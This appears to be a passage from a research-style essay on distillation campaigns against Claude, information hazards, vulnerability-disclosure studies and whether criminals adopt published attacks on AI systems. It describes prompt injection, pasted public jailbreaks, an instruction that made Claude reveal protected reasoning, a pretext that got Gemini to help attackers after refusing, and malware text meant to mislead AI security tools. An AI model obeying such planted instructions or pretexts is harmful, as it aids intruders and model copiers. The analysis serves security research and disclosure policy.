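To accept that an extraction campaign succeeded, one has to accept four separate claims, and the evidence gets weaker with each.

The first is that somebody collected the answers. Anthropic's records should be enough to establish this, although its counts may be too high. Anthropic says that the campaigns used commercial resellers, and that one reseller ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and deliberately mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests, so separating the two requires judgement.

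The second is that the named company was responsible. Anthropic says it matched technical data from the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It also says other companies saw the same activity in some cases. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it. Several American companies and agencies agree on who was responsible, but they share information and have a common interest in the outcome. Anthropic argued in its February post that its findings strengthen the case for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

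The third claim is that the collectors used the answers for training. The best evidence concerns MiniMax. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and found that the timing matched MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. The speed of the switch and the repetitive requests fit a deliberate attempt to copy the model, although an ordinary business might also switch to a better one.

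The last claim, that copying improved the resulting models, has the least support. No published experiment compares a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers with the same model trained without them. IBTimes UK notes that similar answers from two models don't show that one learned from the other. The accused companies were also capable of building good models on their own. The collection probably succeeded, but its benefit is unknown.

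The campaigns generally relied on false accounts or resold access, but the largest also depended on manipulating the model. According to Infobae, every request in the Alibaba campaign carried a fixed instruction that made Claude reveal the step-by-step reasoning it produces before answering, which Anthropic tries to protect. Alibaba accounts for about 80% of the September exchanges in the table, so most of that volume involved manipulation. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and Zhipu of extracting Claude's reasoning. Other requests did not manipulate the model, so a model better at resisting manipulation would not have stopped that copying. Anthropic's February post gives an example that asks only for expert data analysis and would look harmless if it arrived once.

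Defences that protect Claude's reasoning may have helped. Anthropic says early evidence shows that copiers obtained 90% to 99% less data, and that it now often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. Infobae reports that Zhipu gave up on the more advanced Claude Fable because its defences were harder to break, and turned to an older model. Sources quoted by IBTimes UK say the restrictions also pushed Chinese companies towards OpenAI, which would mean some of the copying moved elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware, foreign companies have also bought records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. The developer can't easily detect this method, because the conversations come from genuine customers.

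## How could publicity about an attack lead to misuse?

Publicity about an attack leads to harm only if a hostile person hears of the idea, believes it is worth trying, gains the means to carry it out, finds a target and succeeds. For example, someone who reads that patches on a stop sign can fool a car's software may decide that it would be quicker to cut the sign down, in which case the publication has not led to an attack on an AI system.

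How far a publication takes an attacker depends largely on its form.

| What somebody publishes | What it mainly gives an attacker | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A headline | The idea and, if it reports a success, a reason to try it | A method, the skill to use it and a target |
| A research paper | Better grounds for thinking the attack works, and a method for readers who can follow it | Time and skill to rebuild the attack, and knowledge of the target |
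| Working code | The means, for people with some technical skill | A target, and changes to make the code work there |
| A finished tool | The means, for almost anyone | A target, unless the tool also finds one |

A publication does most harm when it removes the obstacle that stops the largest share of the people who reach it. For example, 1,000 people with bad intentions might read about an attack, 100 of them might think it worthwhile, and 2 of those 100 might have the skill to carry it out. Press coverage that doubled the readership would produce 4 capable attackers. A finished tool could produce 100 with the same readers, because they would no longer need the skill. Storm-2139's customers did not need it either, since they could make forbidden images without knowing how to defeat Microsoft's filters themselves.

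A paper about an attack may give readers less help in carrying it out than they expect. Even specialists such as Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the road-sign attacks without the original code, and most of their attempts on production cars failed.

### Ideas, data, attention and templates

The usual names for these risks come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Four of his categories are most relevant here.

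An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. Bostrom's example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb, an idea that may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Just learning that something is possible can also encourage people to try it. Hiding a line of text in a CV is a minor idea hazard, because any applicant who hears of the trick can work out the rest.

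A data hazard is a risk from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The equivalent for an AI system might be a jailbreak prompt that still works, since someone can copy it without understanding why it works.

Publicity can create an attention hazard even when the information is already public. An adversary has to search through many possible ways to do harm to find a good one, and publicity narrows the search. The NIST taxonomy counts more than 11,000 references on adversarial machine learning, so the search could be long. A news story about the one method that worked on a popular product would shorten it considerably. Warnings can have the same effect. In an often-cited al-Qaeda memo, the writer said that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them.

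Silence can attract attention too, if people notice it. Bostrom points out that an adversary may take an attempt to hide an idea as a sign that it is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

Bostrom uses the term "template hazard" for the risk that others will imitate a model, such as a bad role model, and he notes that firms also copy each other's processes and structures. A detailed account of how Storm-2139 divided the work between toolmakers and resellers could help another gang to organise itself, even if the account left out all the technical details.

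Bostrom catalogued ways that information can do harm, but he did not try to estimate how common or serious those harms are. His categories therefore explain how a headline could cause an attack, but they are not evidence that headlines often do.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders also read what researchers publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide whether attackers or defenders gain more from publication. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2. OpenAI had held back the full version in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of that decision, including the researchers at Brown University who rebuilt the model, borrowed arguments from computer security, where people who find a flaw commonly publish it after giving the developer time to prepare a fix. Shevlane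 and Dafoe doubted that those arguments hold for AI.

How much publicity helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. They might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. To use it, they have to come across the research, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A paper may be of no use to an expert state agency that could have done the research itself, or to a petty fraudster who can't follow it. Publishing code as well helps less skilled people use the research, and publishing a trained model helps those who couldn't afford to train one.

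Research meant for defence can also help attackers, who can test their output against a published detector. In experiments with Grover, a model built to study machine-written fake news, researchers used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognise. The remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector was first trained on many of them.

Publication helps defenders most when they didn't already know about the problem, it leads more people to work on a solution, an effective solution exists, and that solution is easy to distribute. Ordinary software flaws do well on the last two conditions, because developers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher described in 2003. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing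 the locks building by building.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publication would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Faking a voice is an attack that uses AI, though, and attacks on AI systems vary more in how easily defenders can respond. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack on Copilot, for every customer at once because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. A developer can't do that for an open-weight model, because people keep their own copies. The general weakness to prompt injection is harder to remove, so a paper about one such attack may lead to a quick fix for one product while teaching attackers a method that works on others.

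Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common defence of publication, that another group would soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That approach is sensible for setting a rule, because otherwise every group could justify publishing by saying that another group would. It is less helpful for estimating the effect of a single paper. If a rival's paper would have appeared a month later, the earlier one brought any harm forward by a month and may have caused little additional harm.

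### Attempts and successes

A simple model combines the effects on attackers and defenders:

successful attacks = attempts × success rate

Publicity about an attack can help more people attempt it. A fix lowers the share of those attempts that succeed.

In an invented example, criminals make 100 attempts a month to attack an online assistant, and 20% succeed. A researcher publishes the method, and attempts rise to 300 a month. The developer, which runs the assistant on its own servers, installs a fix that cuts the success rate to 5%. Publication has therefore reduced successful attacks from 20 a month to 15, even though attempts have tripled.

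In another invented case, attempts again triple from 100 to 300, but hundreds of companies run their own copies of the assistant and many are slow to install the fix. The success rate falls only from 20% to 15%, so successful attacks rise from 20 to 45. When attempts triple, publication reduces the number of successful attacks only if the success rate falls by more than two-thirds, which here means to below 6.7%.

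A delay in installing a good fix can cancel its benefit for months. If the developer of the online assistant needs a month after publication to install its fix, 60 attacks succeed in that month, which is 40 more than usual. After that, 5 fewer attacks succeed each month than the original 20, so it takes another eight months to offset the extra 40. A developer who has the fix ready on the day of publication avoids this loss.

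A lower success rate doesn't prove that a fix is working, because publicity may attract novices, who fail more often than the experts who were already attacking. If, with no fix in place, the experts continue to make 100 attempts with 20% success and novices add 200 attempts with 5% success, the overall rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the number of successful attacks rises from 20 to 30.

The model also gives all successes equal weight. That is reasonable when comparing one month's spam with the next, but not when comparing spam with an attack that could kill people.

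### What attackers would have found anyway

The invented cases assume that attempts would have stayed at 100 a month without publication. But attackers might have found the method themselves, and publication adds only what they would not soon have found. Suppose that attempts in the case with the slow companies would have risen to 250 anyway, and that nobody would have written a fix without publication. Publication would then have slightly reduced the number of successful attacks, from 50 to 45.

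The best figures on rediscovery concern ordinary software. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected records of more than 2,600 flaws and counted how often different people had independently reported the same one. The rate was 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Earlier estimates were between 1% and 9%. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for about two years until two teams found it within days of each other.

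Most of the flaws in these figures had only one reporter, which is evidence against the claim that attackers will find everything anyway. But the true rate of rediscovery is probably higher than in these figures, because a criminal who quietly uses a flaw won't report it, and nobody else can discover a flaw in the current version once the developer has fixed it.

A leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency provides a rough check that includes attackers. Of five serious flaws in the leak, one had already been found in use by somebody else. Herr and colleagues advise scepticism about the resulting 20% figure, because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its collection leaked.

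Attackers must be much more likely to rediscover an easy attack on an AI system than a difficult one. Phishers did not need a research paper to think of blurring a logo. Computing an adversarial example takes much more expertise. Two research groups independently found an effective way to do it in 2013, but Shevlane and Dafoe expect few people outside the research community to be capable of such original insights. A headline about a crude trick may therefore mostly draw attention to it, while a paper on a difficult attack may give attackers a method they would not otherwise have had for years.

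### When secrecy protects

Peter Swire, a law professor, tried to reconcile many computer experts' view that there is no security through obscurity with the military tradition that loose lips sink ships. In his 2004 model, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the choice between openness and secrecy depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Openness is better if disclosure mainly helps defenders, as supporters of open-source software assume it does, and secrecy is better if it mainly helps attackers, as revealing where a military base has laid its booby traps would. If disclosure would help both sides a great deal, defenders have reason to share the information only among themselves. If it would help neither side much, the information may as well be public.

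In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. An intruder may fall in the first time, but a survivor knows where the pit is and can tell others. Secrecy therefore loses its value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Users of a public chatbot can usually do all of this. Facebook's layered defences make this harder for spammers.

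Dave Aitel objected in a 2004 mailing-list message, *Re: Security & Obscurity*, that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire answered that this isn't always possible when the program is on somebody else's system. Both points apply to language models. An attacker can test a downloaded open-weight model in private for as long as he likes, but tests on Claude normally pass through servers where the operator can notice them and close the attacker's account.

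The case for secrecy is stronger than the slogan against "security through obscurity" suggests. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, has published the argument that a flaw does no damage until someone who might exploit it finds it or learns of it. Secrecy also makes attackers work harder, and their probing may give the defender some warning.

Secrecy fails once attackers know the secret, but defenders seldom know when that has happened. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought that Swire had underestimated how hard it is to judge what attackers learn from each attempt, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. He added that outsiders can't easily tell how well information travels on the underground market. Swire accepted that what attackers learn is often hard to estimate.

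Secrecy also keeps out people who could help. *Strictly Confidential*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that officials who restrict information cut themselves off from outside scientists and engineers. This loss is small if nobody can do anything about the weakness, and Swire's draft says disclosure then mostly teaches more attackers how to exploit it. But even if nobody can make a language model immune to prompt injection, a company that knows of the danger can stop its agent from running commands.

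Keeping an attack quiet is most useful when the defender uses the time to fix the flaw. Cline did not fix the flaw in the five weeks between Khan's private report and his article, and the suspicious tests in January suggest that someone else already knew about it.

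## What happened when software weaknesses were made public?

When somebody publishes a flaw in ordinary software, attacks on it tend to start sooner and sometimes increase, but attackers ignore the great majority of published flaws. Researchers have studied this since the early 2000s using records from decoy computers, antivirus programs and company networks. These records are much better than the data anyone has on attacks against AI systems.

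Even with good records, it is hard to separate the effect of publication from other causes. Popular programs attract both researchers, who publish flaws, and criminals, who want many targets, so publication and attacks would tend to occur together even if criminals never read about the flaws. Publication also makes attacks easier to detect. Once security companies know about a flaw, they write a signature (a pattern that identifies attempts to use it), and the counts start to include attacks that nobody could recognise before. Sometimes a flaw becomes public because somebody investigated an attack that used it.

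### Decoy computers

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used records from 14 honeypots, covering nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to use each one. The honeypots had no real users, so the counts didn't depend on victims noticing or reporting attacks.

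At any time, each flaw was secret, published without a patch (a repair that users install), or patched. The study includes secret flaws only if somebody published them later. Attackers tried to use only 44 of the 328 flaws.

Arora and colleagues estimated the effects in several ways. The table shows two of them, measured in attacks per computer per day.

| Method | Effect of publishing a secret flaw | Effect of patching a published flaw |
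|---|---|---|
| Comparing how the average for each group changed between periods | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| The same, after correcting an apparent error | +0.25 | About 0 |
| Regression that compares each flaw with itself over time | +0.11 | +0.17 |

The paper's table appears to contain a sign error. It records a rise of 1.96 in average daily attacks on published flaws between two periods in January 2003, although the average fell from 2.24 to 0.28. Correcting that one entry removes two-thirds of the estimated effect of publishing and all of the estimated benefit of patching.

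A third method, which accounted for how long each flaw had been public, showed a burst of attacks after publication that faded with time, and far fewer attacks on a published flaw once a patch existed. The methods all showed that publication increased attacks, but their results differed on the size of the increase and on whether a patch reduces attacks or adds to them.

A patch may attract attacks because it shows where the mistake was. When a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came after 40 days on average, compared with 16 days when a patch came out at the same time. Arora and colleagues conclude that attackers learn from patches. This is plausible, but software makers may also have been quickest to patch the flaws that attackers would have wanted most.

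The study followed the same flaws as they went from secret to public, so it is better evidence about cause than a simple count. But only 33 of the flaws became public during the year. Honeypots also record mostly crude attacks that criminals send to every address they can find, and the study measured attempts without knowing how many would have worked on a real computer.

### Before and after disclosure

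*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) reports the largest increases in attacks after disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras studied zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before it is publicly disclosed. They both worked at Symantec, a security company with records of the programs downloaded on 11 million computers, including malicious programs that no one had yet identified. They took files that Symantec's antivirus software later recognised as malicious and searched the older records for their first appearance.

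Researchers found 18 software flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. In that time, attacks using two of the flaws had hit hundreds of thousands of computers or more, and attacks using another had hit about 20,000. The other 15 flaws had each been used against no more than about 100 computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The number of different malicious files also rose steeply, probably because criminals copied working exploits into other malware.

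Some increase is plausible, but the multiples are unreliable. The figures from before disclosure count downloads, while those from after it count detections by antivirus software. The earlier count is also too low, because the method only works when the same program file appears in both sets of records. It misses attackers who altered the file for each victim or hid the attack in a document. Symantec's analysts had reported 24 zero-day flaws that the method didn't find. A low starting count exaggerates any later increase. A rise to 1,000 attacks is a thousandfold increase from one attack, but only a tenfold increase from 100.

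Bilge and Dumitras write that disclosure "causes a significant risk for end-users", which is a stronger claim than their data support. They had no comparison group of flaws that attackers were using but nobody had disclosed. Such a group is hard to assemble because the people who hold secret flaws rarely share them. According to *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, got access to more than 200 of them and reported that such flaws can go undetected for years.

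Attackers may also act because they expect a disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras mention the 2011 attack on the security company RSA, in which the attackers sent their file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. The attackers apparently wanted to use the flaw before disclosure made it less useful. Attacks can therefore increase around the date of disclosure for reasons other than criminals reading the announcement.

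Attackers were already using all 18 flaws before they were made public, so the study can only show what happens when an existing attack becomes public. Its findings may not apply to a flaw that a researcher has found but no attacker knows about.

### Telling some people first

Some companies buy software flaws from the researchers who find them. The buyer tells the software's maker privately and protects its own subscribers before the public announcement. Critics feared that this early protection would help attackers, who could study it and work out the flaw.

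*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) used 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007 to study attacks on published software flaws. The alerts came from 960 client sites of the security company SecureWorks, where intrusion-detection systems checked network traffic for attack signatures. Two buyers of such flaws, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, had handled 2.6% of those published in those years. Attackers had used 153 (12%) of the 1,252 flaws with complete records.

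Selling a flaw to one of these buyers made no clear difference to whether attackers ever used it. In the first week after publication, the risk of an attack was about 73% lower for sold flaws, but attackers used only 39 flaws in their first week, so that difference could be due to chance. Sold flaws also produced about 28% fewer alerts a day, which is a firmer result.

Neither result proves that the buyers' method prevented attacks, because researchers chose which flaws to sell, and those flaws differed from the rest in several ways. For example, attackers could exploit a smaller share of them over a network without other access. Ransbotham and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences like this one, but not for how popular the software was.

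The study also found that flaws that had a signature when they became public had about three times the odds of being exploited as those without one. Ransbotham and colleagues treat this as evidence that attackers learn from signatures. A simpler explanation is that the detection systems could raise an alert only once they had a signature, so an early signature gave them longer to catch attacks that would have happened anyway.

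Ransbotham and Mitra's 2015 paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, apparently used the same alerts. It compared full disclosure, in which the discoverer tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, in which the software's maker or security companies hear first. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. The difference was greater when many flaws became public together, perhaps because defenders were busy.

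In a summary for LSE Business Review, a blog of the London School of Economics, the two explain that attacks also ended sooner after full disclosure. They think publicity hurried defenders into protecting themselves and that attackers moved on when their methods stopped working. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better, and their data don't show whether it is. An attack in the first week usually finds more unprotected computers than one in the tenth, so the same number of attempts could do more harm if they came earlier. Whether they did more harm depends on how much faster defenders acted, which the alerts don't show. People may also choose full disclosure because attackers are already using a flaw, which would make full disclosure look more dangerous than it is.

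### Working code and warnings

There is only weak evidence that publishing exploit code, a program that uses a flaw, helps attackers more than publishing a description of the flaw. It should help them more, because it saves them the work of writing their own code. Arora and colleagues recorded whether code or instructions for exploiting each flaw were public and found no clear effect on the number of attacks. But with only 44 attacked flaws, they could have missed a moderate effect.

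VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws listed in 2025 in CVE, the standard public catalogue. Attackers are known to have used 422 of the flaws from that year, according to BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report* (2026). Even if all 422 had public exploit code, they would be only about 4% of the flaws that did. The share would probably be higher if only working code were counted, since AI tools wrote much of the new code and some of it is useless or misleading.

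Some attackers don't need public exploit code. About a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days, and it treats public exploit code as one warning sign. This is sensible for a company deciding which flaws to patch first, but it does not show that publishing exploit code causes attacks. People write exploits mainly for flaws that are worth exploiting, and sometimes they copy an attack that has already happened.

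A warning can also attract attackers without giving them any code. Stewart and Cross (2013) reviewed cases where someone announced that attackers were already using a flaw. They argue that such announcements help defenders decide which flaws to fix first, but can also attract more attackers by confirming that the flaw can be exploited in practice. This is the kind of attention hazard Bostrom described.

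### How many flaws attackers use, and how soon

The 422 flaws are about 1% of the more than 40,000 published in 2025. The share was 13% among the flaws that Arora and colleagues studied and 12% among those with complete records in the study of markets. Neither figure is comparable with the 1%, because the first study's honeypots recorded every crude attempt and the second study included only flaws for which somebody had written a signature. The 1% is likely to rise, because attackers often start using a flaw years after it becomes public.

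VulnCheck also records when evidence of exploitation first appears for each flaw, whatever its age. The table combines VulnCheck's figures for 2025 with those in its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| Time from publication in the catalogue to first known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
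| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2 to 4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

For most flaws in the first row, publication can't have prompted the first attack. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share in that row had risen from 23.6% in 2024. It has since fallen back to almost the same level. Garrity cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that the catalogue's date is only a rough guide to when a flaw became public.

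In both periods, the first known exploitation of more than 60% of the flaws came over a month after publication. Publication could have contributed to those attacks, but so could other events in the meantime, and some attacks may have begun long before anyone noticed them.

Recent figures also suggest that attacks don't increase in proportion to the number of flaws published. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 8,539 new flaws of high or critical severity in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, while the number newly exploited stayed at about 40. One quarter is too short to show a trend, and Rapid7 had reported a rise from 71 to 146 exploited flaws in 2025. But attackers have limited time and need only a few flaws that work on many computers.

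Some of the newly disclosed flaws were discovered with AI tools. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. Many of these flaws are recent, so attackers may not have had time to use them.

Defenders are slow to install patches even when attacks are under way. The security company Qualys analysed four years of repairs at 10,000 organisations, covering flaws that attackers were known to use, according to VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder*. The share of critical flaws still open a week after disclosure rose from 56% to 63%, although the organisations were handling 6.5 times as many flaws as in 2022.

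### Repairing a program and repairing a model

The record for ordinary software applies directly to much of the software around AI models. VulnCheck reports that attackers have exploited flaws in tools for building models, in gateways that pass requests to them and in AI agents. A programmer can correct the faulty code, and anyone who installs the patch is then normally safe from that flaw. However, Bilge and Dumitras cite research suggesting that more than 10% of security patches have bugs of their own.

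A language model that follows a planted instruction has no faulty line of code to correct. Its developer can train it on examples of the attack or add a filter, but these measures usually only reduce the attack's chance of success. Suppose a jailbreak works on half of all attempts, and a repair cuts that to 5%. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts still has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The repair works well against an attacker who gets one try, such as someone who sends a single malicious email, but it helps against a persistent chatbot user mainly if the operator notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

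The same weakness may also exist in other companies' models. Software has a similar problem when many products share a library, but one fix to the library can work for all of them, whereas each language model developer has to make and test its own. However, a published attack won't necessarily work on other systems. The road-sign attacks, for example, mostly failed on production cars.

Repairs are hardest to deliver to models that people have downloaded. A company that uses an open-weight model to answer its email has good reason to install a version that better resists prompt injection, as it would a patch. But when someone downloads a model to get forbidden answers, the owner of the copy is the attacker, who has no reason to replace a copy that gives those answers with one that refuses.

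For this reason, the results for full disclosure offer only limited reassurance about AI. The attacks that Ransbotham and Mitra studied started sooner but also ended sooner, apparently because defenders protected their systems. Publishing a jailbreak for a downloaded model could make misuse start sooner with nothing to end it later.

Unlike most software, a hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can change it for every user at once, as Microsoft did with Copilot. This avoids a week in which 63% of customers remain unprotected. Attackers also don't receive a patch that they can compare with the old version, which is a considerable benefit if patches explain why attacks on the honeypots came after 16 days instead of 40.

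The advantage is smaller if the developer keeps older models available, because attackers can switch to those, as Zhipu reportedly did with Claude. Changing the hosted model also doesn't fix weaknesses in the customer's own design, such as the freedom Cline gave its agent.

Nobody has repeated the software studies for attacks on AI models. Those studies relied on a catalogue that gives each flaw a number and a date, and on signatures that match an attack to a flaw. A jailbreak is harder to track because users can keep rewording it, and two versions may share no recognisable text. The 1% rate for software flaws can't simply be applied to AI either, because a research paper may describe one weakness in one product or a method that works on dozens of products. To measure the effect of publishing an attack on a model, researchers would need dated records of attempts before and after publication,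 and of attempts at similar unpublished attacks. For hosted models, most of those records belong to the companies that run them.

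## Have criminals taken up published attacks on AI?

Attackers have copied jailbreaks from public websites and used hacking programs that other people published. But there seems to be no clear public case of a criminal taking an attack from a research paper and using it against a deployed AI system.

To trace such a case, an investigator would need to know when the method became public, find a later attack by a threat actor, and connect the two, for example through copied text or code. A similar method isn't enough, because two people can come up with the same idea independently, especially a simple one. The table lists the closest candidates.

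| Published method | Evidence of later use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that make AI assistants leak data, published in 2025 | Google found no significant use on public web pages | Not applicable |
| Jailbreaks from public websites | State-backed hackers pasted them into Google's Gemini | Failed |
| A hacking program containing text meant to mislead AI security tools | Attackers used the program in real operations | Unknown |
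| The flaw in Cline's coding agent | An intruder used Cline's publishing key eight days after the flaw became public, but suspicious tests had begun earlier | Unwanted software in about 4,000 downloads |
| Distillation | AI developers say competitors collected millions of answers | Benefit to the competitors unknown |

### Prompts for stealing data

During 2025 security researchers published prompts that could make an AI assistant hand over private data. Google searched the public web for planted instructions and found no significant number of attacks that used these prompts or anything similarly advanced. In April 2026 it concluded that attackers had not yet used the research at scale. There were cruder attempts. According to SecurityWeek, some pages contained instructions for AI systems to collect login details and send them to an email address.

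Google's conclusion is reasonable for public web pages, but its search didn't cover email or most social media and could have missed a published prompt with unusual wording. A criminal who copied EchoLeak, for example, would leave traces in the victim's mailbox and Microsoft's records, but not in a web archive.

Google may also have looked too early. The last snapshot in its comparison was from February 2026, when a prompt published in December had been public for about two months. VulnCheck's records show that attackers often start using a flaw in ordinary software more than a year after its publication.

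### Jailbreaks copied from public websites

The best evidence of copying comes from Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025). Google's analysts, with help from a language model, examined what known state-backed groups had typed into the Gemini web application. These included hacking groups from more than 20 countries and groups that spread propaganda. Google told TechTarget that it did the research over 2024 (*Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*).

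Google reported "a handful of cases" in which attackers pasted public jailbreaks into Gemini and changed little except the request at the end. One hacking group did this to get help with coding. Gemini carried out a harmless conversion but refused the follow-up request. The group then used another public jailbreak to ask for a program that floods a website with traffic. Gemini refused again, and the group gave up. Other attackers reworded a refused request or sent it several times. According to Google, none of these attempts got past Gemini's safeguards.

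Copied text is unlikely to be a coincidence, so this is good evidence that attackers look for public jailbreaks and try them. It doesn't show that they learn from academic research, because Google's example of the kind of prompt they used comes from GitHub, where enthusiasts as well as researchers post jailbreaks. The report also covers state-backed groups, so it doesn't show how often ordinary criminals do the same.

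The failures are harder to interpret. Developers can read public websites too, and they have had time to block a jailbreak that has circulated for months. Google doesn't give the age of the prompts, so its results may not apply to new ones. Refusals are also easier to spot in the records than successful jailbreaks. Google also has a commercial interest in reporting that its safeguards worked.

### What changed after January 2025

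By the end of 2025, attackers had had some success with a simpler approach, which was to give a model innocent but false reasons for their requests. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a group linked to China that asked Gemini for weaknesses in a computer it had broken into. Gemini refused, but gave useful information when the group asked again under a pretext. The group then used the same pretext for other work, including phishing. An Iranian group also tried pretexts, but in one exchange it pasted in a script that revealed the address of its own control server, which helped Google disrupt its campaign.

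This jailbreak was used in the real world and worked, but it should not count as the uptake of a published attack. The group may have read about false pretexts in public jailbreaks, where they are common. It may equally have made up its own, as people often do when they are refused something.

Google's next update, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), says that the state-backed groups Google tracks made no direct attacks on leading models during 2025. This seems to contradict the November report, unless Google doesn't count jailbreaks as direct attacks. The update also describes a Chinese group that posed as a security researcher to get help with planning intrusions.

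According to the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers had still not achieved a breakthrough against the core safeguards of leading models by early 2026. They had found it more useful to tamper with the software around the models. Some published malicious add-ons for OpenClaw. The criminal group TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models, and used its access to LiteLLM and similar projects to steal cloud credentials. It made money from these by working with ransomware and extortion gangs. These are old methods of attacking software suppliers, and TeamPCP did not need to deceive a model.

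*AI risk and resilience* (September 2026), a report from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes attacks as moving from direct chat prompts towards complex indirect injections and compromised AI software. The report draws on Mandiant's own tests of clients' systems as well as real intrusions, so this description isn't evidence that criminals have adopted researchers' published prompts.

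Anthropic's figures on a larger group of attackers don't show whether criminals have taken up published attacks either. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted 13,873 recorded actions using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They found, for example, that 69% of the account holders used Claude to develop tools such as malware. But ATT&CK is a catalogue of attacks on other people's computers, so it is poorly suited to recording how a user got round Claude's own safeguards. The figures don't show how many of the 832 used a jailbreak, or whether any of them had copied one from a published source.

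### Published tools

Attackers take up published work more readily when it comes as a finished program. In its May report, Google describes one Chinese group that used software from GitHub to pool many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and another that tried a public script to open paid accounts automatically. Such tools help attackers share costs, get round usage limits and keep working when a provider bans an account. A group with suspected links to China also used public frameworks for AI-driven security testing against a Japanese technology company. That group used AI to attack rather than attacking an AI system, but the case shows that hackers follow what other people publish. The trend seems to be continuing, since the November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly deploy frameworks that combine several autonomous agents.

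FruitShell, a program that gives an intruder remote control of a computer, contains text meant to stop AI security tools from detecting or analysing it. Google lists the program as publicly available and says that attackers have used it in real operations. The Skynet malware tried the same idea without success, and Google doesn't report whether FruitShell's text works any better. Anyone who chose FruitShell for its remote control would also have used its attack on AI, perhaps without knowing it was there. The number of attackers who use a method could therefore be much higher than the number who chose it.

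Distillation is the published technique used most against AI developers, if their accusations are right. In February 2026 Google reported frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to copy its models. One campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and Google says it recognised the attempt as it happened. Keeping research on model extraction secret would have done little to stop the people who copied models, because they could learn distillation without a paper about attacks, and Google itself sells tools for it.

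### Communities and markets for jailbreaks

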